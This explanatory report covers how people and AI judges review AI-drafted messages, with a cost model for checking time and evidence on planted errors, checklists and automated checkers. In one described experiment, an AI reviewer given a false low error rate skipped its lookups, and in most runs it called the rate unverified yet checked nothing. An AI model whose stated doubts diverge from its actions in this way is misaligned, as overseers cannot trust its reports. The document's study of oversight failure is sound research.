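Other routine figures, such as edit rate and review speed, can also mislead. The physicians in the Biro study edited many faulty drafts without fixing the errors, so a high edit rate doesn't guarantee that reviewers are correcting them. In a mathematical model from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a worker who overestimates the AI finishes sooner and lets more errors through.

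When an organisation plants errors, it knows in advance which drafts are defective and can count how many of them reviewers catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends combining such tests with other evidence that human approval works, including approval times, edit rates, rejection rates and a sample of reviews. In the tests, reviewers receive materially incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect. The paper argues that if approval turns out to be a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states.

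### Why finding an omission may mean redoing the work

Reviewers can miss an omission because nothing in the draft points to it. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) gives the example of a legal draft that leaves out a controlling authority, an earlier decision that binds the court. A lawyer can look up every case the draft cites and still not learn of the missing one. Williams concludes that a lawyer can find such an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do, and that reviewing the output can't discharge the lawyer's duty even in principle.

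Omissions are also common, at least in medical drafting. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five hallucinations (statements that the patient's record does not support). *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences in AI-generated summaries that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. The paper explains that a clinician can see a wrong statement and delete it, but must recall the consultation to notice that something is missing.

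There is strong evidence that omissions are harder for automated checkers to catch than other errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. The judges usually scored the flawed note lower when it contained something false, but did little better than chance when it left something out.

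The evidence on human reviewers is thinner and less consistent. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of planted false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of planted false negatives, where it missed something that was. But the physicians in the Biro study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each, according to Fox and colleagues. That comparison is weak evidence because it rests on only four defective drafts. The similar rates may mean only that the physicians checked neither kind of error closely, since most also missed a misspelled medicine name in plain view.

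Williams's conclusion is probably too strong for routine messages. With a list of required contents on the screen, a reviewer can spot a missing return deadline without rewriting the email. However, the list covers only the omissions that somebody foresaw. Suppose the customer with the £85 coat adds at the end of her email that the zip broke the first time she wore it. The coat is now faulty as well as the wrong size, and she may have rights that don't depend on the 30-day returns period. A draft that gives the right deadline and amount but ignores the zip would satisfy every item on the list. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to read her whole email and work out what a good reply would cover, which is most of the thinking needed to write one.

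## How much checking does a draft need?

A reviewer usually finds less in each extra minute spent on a draft than in the minute before, so at some point they would do more good by moving on. That point depends on how often drafts are wrong, how quickly the reviewer finds a mistake and how serious a missed error would be. Lijo combines these in a short model based on search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s.

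### Checking as a search

The model has four quantities:

- *q* is the share of drafts that contain a defect.
- *k* is the average number of minutes a reviewer needs to find a defect that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect.
- *c* is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend them. (In the earlier formula for the rejection rate, *c* stood for the catch rate.)

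If the reviewer checks a defective draft for *V* minutes, her chance of finding the defect is:

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

With *k* at one minute, she finds 63% of defects in one minute, 86% in two and 95% in three. The average cost of a draft is the checking time, plus the repair of defects she finds, plus the later cost of defects she misses:

cost = *V* + *q* × *R* × (1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)) + *q* × *c* × e^(−*V*/*k*)

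Before she starts, checking saves *q* × (*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes for each minute she puts in. It is worth starting only if that is more than one, which means that *q* must be above a threshold:

*q*\* = *k*/(*c* − *R*)

As she continues, the saving shrinks in proportion to e^(−*V*/*k*). She should stop when another minute of checking saves only a minute, which happens at:

*V*\* = *k* × ln(*q*/*q*\*)

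The share of drafts that go out with an error is then *q* × e^(−*V*\*/*k*), which works out as exactly *q*\*.

### A shop with 200 emails a day

Suppose an AI drafts 200 emails a day for a shop, and 5%, or ten a day, contain an error. The reviewer needs one minute on average to find an error and two to repair it, and an error she misses takes up an hour. Catching an error therefore saves 58 minutes, so the threshold is 1/58, or about 1.7%. The error rate is 2.9 times that, so she should spend ln 2.9, or about 1.06 minutes, on each email.

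That makes 213 minutes of checking a day. She catches between six and seven of the ten errors and misses about 3.4. Repairs take 13 minutes and the missed errors take up 207, so the total is 433 minutes. If she approved everything unread, the errors would take up 600 minutes, so checking saves 167.

On these numbers, releasing a third of the errors is the right policy, because catching one more would take over 58 minutes of checking. But the right policy depends heavily on *c*, which should include the customer's loss as well as staff time. If an escaped error caused a loss of ten hours instead of one, the reviewer should spend 3.4 minutes on each email. Checking would then take more than 11 hours a day, and only one error would escape every three days.

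### Why a better model makes the work faster but not cleaner

The table shows what happens in the same shop as the AI improves and the reviewer adjusts her checking to match.

| AI's error rate | Faulty drafts a day | Checking per email | Checking per day | Escaped errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 2.45 min | 490 min | 3.4 |
| 10% | 20 | 1.76 min | 352 min | 3.4 |
| 5% | 10 | 1.06 min | 213 min | 3.4 |
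| 2.5% | 5 | 0.37 min | 74 min | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2 | None | None | 2.0 |

Customers see no improvement as the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2.5%. Each halving saves the reviewer about 0.7 minutes per email, and she stops checking at the same level of remaining risk as before. Her catch rate falls from 91% to 31%, although she is neither tired nor careless. Customers benefit only when the error rate drops below 1.7%, because she no longer checks the emails and every further improvement reaches customers directly.

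If the reviewer could find an error in 30 seconds instead of a minute, escaped errors would halve to 1.7 a day and she would spend less time on each email. Lijo notes that both predictions are untested.

### The cost of trusting the AI too much

Suppose the reviewer thinks the error rate is 1.67%, a third of its true value. That is just below the threshold, so she stops checking. She saves 226 minutes a day on checking and repairs, but the extra errors that escape take up 393 minutes later, a net loss of 167 minutes. A manager who timed only the reviewers would miss this loss and see an improvement.

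More generally, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* loses *k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft. Once she has stopped checking altogether, *m* in the formula stays at *q*/*q*\*, here 2.9, because she can't check any less. Overestimating the error rate loses less time. If she thought it was 15%, she would check too much and lose 86 minutes a day, about half as much. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore guess high.

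Even a reviewer who knows the error rate may check too little if someone else bears the consequences of errors. In this shop, checking is worthwhile only if a missed error wastes more than 22 minutes. An error that wastes an hour of the company's and the customer's time may cause the reviewer only ten minutes of embarrassment, so it makes sense for her to approve drafts unread. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. Workers in the model choose whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. A slight difference in verification skill can abruptly change how a worker works, and some workers become less valuable to their employer after getting the AI, even though they act rationally.

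An organisation can use the same trade-off to decide whether a tool is worth having. Lijo calculates the break-even loss per error by dividing the time a tool saves per task by the number of extra errors it lets through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth having only if the loss from each extra error is less than 600 minutes.

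Lijo also calculates this figure for an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants who had the model and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those working alone, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. The break-even figure is about 47 minutes per wrong answer, and few wrong answers to a client could be corrected that quickly.

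### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft was a brief with nine financial figures, and some drafts contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up any figure in the companies' filings. Its prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

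When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of its reviews included no lookups. At 5%, about half covered all nine figures, and at 10% and above, all of them did. The formula instead predicts that checking increases gradually.

Lijo then set the true error rate at 30% but gave it as 3% in the prompt. In 29 of 40 reviews the model looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. None did when the prompt gave the true rate. By the time values in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in errors. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% was unverified and then looked up nothing.

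These results can't show how people would behave. The experiment used a single model with all the costs written into its prompt, and at a stated rate of 3% a full check wasn't worth its cost, so the model was largely doing the arithmetic it had been given. Human reviewers rarely have those figures. The model also corrected the error every time it looked up the relevant figure, whereas the physicians in the Biro study often edited a faulty draft and left the error in. Because nine lookups found every planted error, the experiment couldn't test whether a constant share of errors escapes when checking is imperfect.

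### How many clean drafts justify stopping

Checking should stop when the error rate is below *q*\*, but an organisation can only estimate that rate by auditing drafts. If the true rate were exactly *q*\*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drafts were all sound would be (1 − *q*\*)^*n*. For the shop, that chance falls below 5% at 173 drafts. Lijo approximates the number of drafts needed for 95% confidence as 3/*q*\*.

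This test is hard to pass. An AI with a 1% error rate is good enough to go unchecked in this shop, but it has only an 18% chance of producing 173 sound drafts in a row. Allowing one faulty draft raises the required sample to about 275. The auditors also have to be far more thorough than ordinary reviewers. If they find only half the errors, the shop needs about 346 apparently clean drafts. If an escaped error takes up ten hours, the shop needs nearly 1,800 clean drafts, even with auditors who catch every error.

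The drafts in Lijo's experiment passed this kind of test. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, and about 67 clean briefs would have been enough given the costs in the prompt. Lijo could have skipped the review, but he knew that only because he had counted the errors.

A clean sample also covers only one kind of task. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of financial paperwork through four AI models. Accuracy was 100% for copying fixed details from a document and about 80% for reconciling a balance with a list of transactions. One model scored 93% overall but only 32% on reconciliation. The shop would therefore need separate samples for refund replies and delivery questions, and new ones when the model changes.

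Even a passed test justifies ending human review only on the basis of average cost. Without a reviewer, the email tool becomes a chatbot that answers customers on its own, so it no longer belongs in the moderate-risk tier.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, but she may not learn it from experience alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without those answers, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. A help desk reviewer's situation is closer to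 the second, since she seldom learns which of the emails she approved were wrong.

Reviewers can still miss many errors even when they know how common errors are. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells and knew what share were cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

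The model also assumes that errors are no harder to find when they are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other items about equally well at either rate, but they were less willing to report a target when targets were rare. The size of this drop in willingness did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. This research concerns images, so it applies to emails only by analogy. It is also one reason to plant errors, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that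 adding known targets helped people spot the real ones.

If rarer errors do take reviewers longer to find, a better AI could even let more errors reach customers. Suppose an upgrade halves the shop's error rate to 2.5%, but the reviewer now needs two minutes to find an error instead of one. The threshold for checking rises to 3.4%, above the new error rate, so the shop stops checking and five errors a day escape instead of 3.4. Customers are worse off, even though the total time the shop spends on checking and errors falls from 433 minutes a day to 300.

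The exponential curve is another simplification. It implies that the reviewer can find something from the first second and never quite finishes, whereas checking an email against a short list takes a fixed time. If every item takes equally long and is equally likely to be wrong, she should check the whole list or none of it. Lijo also simulated searches that speed up or slow down over time. In these simulations the logarithmic rule failed, but over-trust still made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons.

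A reviewer will miss some errors however long she looks, such as a breach of a rule she has never heard of. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes such errors in a similar model. If two of the shop's ten daily errors are of this kind, the best checking time falls to 0.84 minutes and she misses 5.4 errors.

Finally, the model allows only one defect per draft. An email can state the wrong refund amount and also leave out the return deadline, and a reviewer who has just fixed the amount may think she is done. The model then understates the number of errors that reach customers.

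For these reasons, the figure of 1.06 minutes is only a starting point. An organisation can estimate *k* for its own reviewers by planting errors. If reviewers spend a minute on each email and catch 40% of the planted errors, *k* is about two minutes.

### Hours needed and staff available

The shop needs 226 minutes a day for checking and repairs, which one person can manage. If the same person also handles the errors that checking misses, the total is more than seven hours. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that an AI tool relieves an overloaded team only if the total time spent reviewing drafts and correcting missed errors is less than the time needed to do the work by hand. In the shop, each email takes about 2.2 minutes in total, so the tool would not help a team that could write sound emails in two minutes each.

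Averages can also mislead here, because a few long corrections hold up everyone behind them in the queue. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but customers wait longer unless the team was already busy more than about 76% of the time.

If the shop's reviewer has only two hours for checking, she can give each email 36 seconds, and about 5.5 errors get through. A third hour would stop another 1.4 errors and save about 82 minutes, so it would be worth spending, but a busy team may not have it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays all the others, which raises the error rate at which checking is worthwhile. If the delay makes each minute of review count as two, the shop's threshold doubles to 3.4% and 6.9 errors get through. If each minute counts as three, the reviewer stops checking. Busy periods often bring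 harder cases too, so drafts may get the least checking when their quality is lowest.

Reviewers catch more errors in the same time when they focus on the drafts most likely to be wrong. Suppose half of the shop's emails are refund replies with an error rate of 9% and half are order updates with an error rate of 1%. Under the formula, a reviewer spends 1.65 minutes on each refund reply and only glances at each order update before approving it. Checking then takes 165 minutes a day instead of 213, and 2.7 errors get through instead of 3.4.

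Checking some drafts less than others works only if something reliably separates risky drafts from safe ones. When Ahuja required AI tools to cite their sources and state their confidence, reviewers needed to check only 49% of the output, and errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Reviewers had to check all the output from tools that stated no confidence. But on summaries of real company filings, stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing correct output from incorrect output. A customer email may be more like a summary than a form.

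Benefit offices in the United States have a similar shortage. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on food assistance payments before they go out. In one real case, experienced staff needed just under 5 minutes to check a household's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. In the simulation, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags that point to specific errors. That result assumes the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, which nobody has yet shown. The AI also could not flag income that an applicant never disclosed.

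Hiring more reviewers may only delay a shortage of them if the number of drafts keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the reviewing workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones the shortage by 2.6 years. The shortage is also hard to notice, because managers learn mainly about the errors that reviewers catch, and hurried reviewers catch fewer. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promoted examiners get fewer hours per application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and on average those patents were less likely to be valid.

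## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

When reviewing hours are short, an organisation can still try to help its reviewers find more errors in the same time. In Lijo's model, that means lowering *k*, the minutes a reviewer needs to find an error. Researchers have tested many ways to do this, with mixed results. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. An organisation should therefore plant errors before and after it adopts a method, to see whether its own reviewers improve.

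### Links from claims to their sources

A link beside a claim opens the passage the claim came from, so the reviewer can compare two short texts instead of searching a long one. In the coat email, the words "until 1 April" would link to the delivery record and the 30-day clause.

Links help only if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. The length of the linked passage matters for the same reason. In a study in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people preferred short, exact passages to the longer ones that a search tool retrieved. But a passage can also be too short, like one that named a police officer in a use-of-force record without showing whether he had used any force.

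Some evidence suggests that links to the analysis behind a chatbot's claims help people notice errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two experiments, each with 90 people, on a chatbot's claims about data such as website clicks. Some people saw these links, some saw computer code and some saw neither. When the chatbot made occasional errors, people with links seemed to rate the wrong claims as less accurate than the others did.

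Reviewers who doubt a claim don't always correct it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written answers about scientific papers. Their tool split each answer into separate claims, matched the claims to evidence, and marked unsupported claims and points the answer had left out. Participants trusted the AI less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but they didn't make more changes to its text. They were short of time and found the screen cluttered.

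A link may also lead to the wrong source, such as an outdated help page. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that the user still has to judge whether the cited passage supports the statement. Links also can't reveal an omission, such as a missing return deadline, because there is no claim to link.

### A list of required facts

A reviewer can find omissions by checking the draft against a list of what it should contain, written before anyone reads the draft. The best evidence for such lists comes from AI judges, models that grade other models' output.

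In August 2026, Fox and colleagues found that their AI judges often overlooked omissions in clinical notes, and tested ways to reduce this weakness. Eight versions of a judge read a consultation transcript and a note, then gave a single overall verdict or score. They ranked a flawed note below its correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but when something had been left out they did so in only 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

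In practice, a judge reviews one note without its paired version for comparison. Its usefulness then depends on its detection rate (the share of flawed notes it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound notes it flags). The table gives both rates, based on 293 notes with an omission and 112 sound notes.

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, average of eight | 8.3% | 6.5% |
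| Overall yes/no verdict, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate fact list, each fact checked | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts, then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes/no judge flagged the most omissions, but it also flagged nearly a third of the sound notes. The two methods that listed facts caught far more omissions per false alarm.

To build the separate fact list, a model reads only the transcript and lists about 39 important facts. A second pass removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The system then checks whether each fact is in the note and flags the note if any critical fact is absent. On notes held out from prompt optimisation, this rule flagged 27 of the 131 notes with an omission (20.6%) and one of the 47 sound notes (2.1%). The researchers devised the rule after seeing those results, but it detected 27.8% of the omissions in the other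 notes.

Only about a third of the improvement came from the list alone, and most came from answering "present" or "absent" for each fact. When the researchers averaged the same answers into one score, detection fell from 20.6% to 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. A person using a list should probably also tick each item separately and hold the draft if any essential one is missing.

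Even the best of these methods missed most omissions. The separate list never flagged a note that restated the missing fact elsewhere, usually under another heading. It was also worse than the ordinary judges at ranking notes with false statements, so it needs a second check alongside it. It did identify the missing fact, but it cost $0.45 a note, compared with about $0.05 for the single prompt. On real notes from commercial products, its detection rate rose to 51.7%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, to 22.4%.

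People may gain less from lists than AI judges do, since the physicians in the Biro study missed omissions and factual errors about equally often. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar aid on twelve employees of a technology firm, who judged answers that an AI agent had found on the web. The employees identified 65% of the wrong answers when they had a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, 52% when they had citations and 39% when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps. They took longest with the checklist, about nine minutes per wrong answer compared with five with citations. This is weak evidence, because each format was tested on different questions and the gap between 65% and 52% is only three judgements.

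The researchers then built the checklist into a new interface and tested it on twelve people. The participants found errors faster than with the old interface, but their accuracy hardly changed. With the new interface, they were also more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

The list of assumptions may still be worth copying. In an earlier test, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. In six attempts it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. A line reading "youth price estimated" would have been hard to miss.

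Besides its standing list for refund replies, a help desk needs a short list of the points each customer raised. For the coat email, it would read "too small, wants £85 back, zip broke on first wear". Software can write this list from the customer's message without access to the draft. The reviewer can then check the draft against each point, and would notice that it ignored the broken zip.

### The reviewer's own answer first

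A reviewer who decides what the reply should say before opening the draft can't simply agree with the draft. For the coat email, she would read the customer's message and the policy, then enter "refund, £85, by 1 April". The software would compare her entries with the draft and show any difference. If this took 30 seconds per email, it would add 100 minutes of work a day in the shop that handles 200 emails a day. It therefore suits refund decisions better than routine delivery updates.

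Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing, because they make the user think before continuing. *AI Watchdog* reports that when people make single decisions, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing all failed. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

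The results for longer drafts are no clearer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the five contained a planted error. Before judging the draft, participants either answered questions about what the plan assumed, considered what would happen if a step changed, did both or did neither.

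People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those who considered changed steps accepted them most often, but neither group differed reliably from people who had no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result for accuracy reversed, and the odds of a correct judgement with the assumptions questions were less than half the odds with no questions. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions, but it's unclear from their data whether these questions help or harm.

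Reviewers' opinions of a method are a poor guide to how well it works, so a manager who chooses by asking which one they like may pick a weak one. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, but the group that received them accepted the most faulty drafts. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the forcing methods that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating.

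### Shorter sessions and fewer, larger decisions

In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. The automated checker's rate stayed flat, which suggests the later commands were no harder to recognise. The drop is a reason to keep sessions short, although Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores attention.

Splitting the review into sessions would be easy to try. At 1.06 minutes per email, the shop's reviewer could check her 200 emails in four sessions of 50, each lasting just under an hour, and do other work in between. The shop could plant errors at random points in each session to learn whether she misses more towards the end, and shorten the sessions if she does.

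Another approach is to ask reviewers for fewer decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans and 3% of its individual permission prompts, so they may look harder at the plans. A plan arrives before work starts and gives the user something substantial to read.

However, a plan contains more to object to. Suppose users object to 3% of steps and reject a plan if they object to any step in it. They would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97^16), even if they examined each step no more carefully than a single prompt. To find out whether users examine plans more closely, researchers would have to plant the same fault in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others, then compare how many notice it.

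A result can be wrong even when a reviewer has approved a sensible plan. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A help desk can reasonably ask for one decision on a complete reply instead of separate approvals for the lookup, the amount and the wording, as long as the reviewer reads the whole reply.

### A second reviewer

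An error that one reviewer misses is often hard for the next one too. Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors would together catch three quarters if their misses were unrelated, but they catch fewer when they tend to miss the same ones. Anthropic's figures show this overlap between people and software. The software checker missed 116 dangerous commands. Testers would have stopped about 16 of those at their usual blocking rate of 13.6%, but they stopped only six.

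A second reviewer helps most when she knows things the first doesn't. If a draft reply is about a refund for a faulty coat, one reviewer might know the returns policy and the other consumer law. The same is true of AI reviewers. Litvak found that models from different developers caught surprisingly different errors, so pooling their findings worked well.

Either reviewer must be able to hold the draft, because Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote can make matters worse. But letting either reviewer hold a draft also increases false rejections. If each wrongly rejects 3% of sound drafts, together they could hold up almost 6%.

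Reading everything twice can take more time than it saves. In the shop, a second reader who spent as long on each email as the first would need another 213 minutes a day. Under Lijo's formula, she would catch about 2.3 of the 3.4 errors that the first reader missed, which would save only about 130 minutes. A second reader is easier to justify for large refunds, where a missed error does far more harm than the loss of an hour.

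### Planted errors with feedback

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them, because a reviewer can find out immediately whether she caught the mistake. After she decides, the system shows her the mistake and returns the draft without it for her approval. The gate must block the faulty version even if she approves it.

The case for this method is mostly indirect. Becker and colleagues found that adding known targets to images helped, and Jones and colleagues found that revealing the right answers helped. Planting also makes errors less rare. If 1% of the shop's 200 daily emails are faulty, planting two more errors a day doubles the number the reviewer encounters.

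Part of the benefit may come from reminding people that the AI makes mistakes, which a warning can do with less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments with a fictitious medical classification task, in which warnings reduced people's tendency to adopt a faulty AI's bias. But reviewers can't learn from a warning what they personally overlook.

Good planted errors are hard to write. AI models caught the errors in Litvak's first set too easily, and he had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make better ones. Deleting a fact is hard because documents often repeat it. If an email gives the return deadline in both the first and last paragraphs, deleting one mention doesn't create an omission. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 passed their checks.

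*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a sensible order of work: establish the right answer independently, save a verified copy, then introduce one known change. Planted errors should also resemble the AI's real ones. If every planted error is a wildly wrong price, reviewers will learn to look for prices that are far off. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests spreading altered items throughout a task rather than placing them only at the start, although the study didn't test this.

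It takes time to measure a reviewer's catch rate with planted errors. If she catches 20 of 50, her measured rate is 40%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 54%. At two planted errors a day, the shop would need five working weeks to get even that estimate.

### An automated checker that runs first

An automated checker can scan every draft before the reviewer reads it and mark passages that look wrong. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and the reviewer can go straight to the marked passages. But she may then stop checking the rest of the draft.

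*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) measured how an AI's mistakes affect people looking for visual defects in video games. When the AI overlooked a defect, testers working with it were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for testers working alone. Testers who had both the AI and detailed background information did about as well as those working alone, at 35.7%. The AI's false alarms also misled testers, even those with the extra information.

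A checker can still help overall if it finds enough errors. Suppose reviewers catch 34.8% of errors alone. With a checker, they fix everything it marks but find only 24.6% of the rest. If the checker marks half of the errors, the total caught rises to 62%. If it marks only 20.6%, as Fox and colleagues' rule did on the held-out notes, the total is 40%, barely above the 34.8% they catch alone. These rates come from different tasks, so the calculation only illustrates the trade-off.

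Highlights based on an AI's own uncertainty can miss errors, and *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for producing such highlights, warns that readers may assume the unmarked text has been checked. The method is least likely to mark an error when the model confidently repeats the same false claim every time. For example, a model that had learned the old refund period could state "14 days" every time, and the highlights would probably skip it.

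Highlights don't reliably save time either. In the main test of *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations with one of three kinds of highlight or with none. No kind made them consistently faster, even one that marked passages other professionals had changed. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two thirds of the translators who had them were slower on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to a factor of three.

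Marking the evidence for an AI answer can make people trust the answer too much. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting the facts behind each answer helped them decide faster, but it also made them more inclined to believe the answer was right.

False alarms are another drawback, and they can outnumber correct flags when most drafts are sound. If ten of the shop's 200 emails leave something out, a checker with Fox and colleagues' held-out rates would flag two of those ten and four of the 190 sound ones. Two thirds of its flags would be wrong, and a reviewer who sees this every day may start dismissing them all. *Who Does What?* mentions this kind of alert fatigue among physicians.

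As Naito argues, an AI that checks another AI must itself be checked, and the test needs a reliable answer key. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as unsupported. The researchers used an AI model to sort the misses, and it classified 64% of them as mistakes in the human labels. A shop that tests a checker on its own emails should therefore review the apparent misses before concluding that the checker was wrong.

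The shop could also hide the checker's flags until the reviewer has made a first decision, then require her to respond to each flag before release. She would search the whole draft herself and still get the checker's help with what she missed. This takes longer than starting from the flags, and the shop would have to plant errors the checker can't detect to find out whether she keeps searching.

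## How should AI-drafted customer messages be reviewed?

A reviewer has seven things to check in a customer message, even if it is only five lines long. Each check involves comparing the draft with something else, so reading the draft through is not enough.

| Check | Compare the draft with | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The customer's account | The reply is addressed to another customer with the same surname |
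| Account facts | The order or account record | The delivery date is wrong |
| Policy | The current version of the rule | The draft refuses a refund under last year's policy |
| Promises and admissions | What the reviewer may agree to | The draft offers a free replacement, but the shop only offers repairs |
| Required notices | A standing list for that type of message | The return deadline is missing |
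| Tone | The customer's own message | The draft answers a bereaved customer cheerfully |
| Omissions | A list of the points the customer raised | The draft ignores the broken zip |

Software can do much of the checking of recipients and account facts, where errors do occur. In a study of AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford Health Care, the errors listed in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) include drafts that greeted the patient by the wrong name or contained another patient's data.

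Promises and admissions are easy to miss because they often look like courtesy. "We're sorry our courier damaged your parcel" admits that the courier was at fault, perhaps before anyone has investigated. "You'll have it by Friday" is a promise. For each sentence, a reviewer can ask whether the customer could later quote it to support a claim. Refusals need the same care, since a customer who is wrongly refused may give up money they are owed.

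Tone matters most when the customer is already upset. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 50 negative messages from patients. The AI's replies were about three times as long as the clinicians' and risked inflaming the conversation. The study used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, but reviewers should still check for long, soothing replies to angry customers.

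### Three classes of message

Most help desks cannot give every message all seven checks at full depth, but they can sort messages by how an error would affect the customer.

| Class | What the reply does | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Repeats a fact and commits the company to nothing new | Delivery status, opening hours | Confirm the recipient and the fact |
| Commitment-making | Grants, refuses, promises or admits something | Refunds, cancellations, fare conditions | Make all seven checks with the policy open |
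| Sensitive | Deals with distress, safety, a legal threat or a serious complaint | A bereavement, a suspected fraud, an injury | A trained specialist decides on the answer, then makes all seven checks |

The system should classify both the customer's message and the draft, and use the higher class if they differ. A customer might ask where her parcel is and mention that the last one gave her child a rash. A draft that only gives the delivery date would look routine because it leaves out the rash, which makes the case sensitive.

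Some messages, such as those from cancer patients, are too dangerous for this queue and belong in a higher risk tier. Hu and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited.

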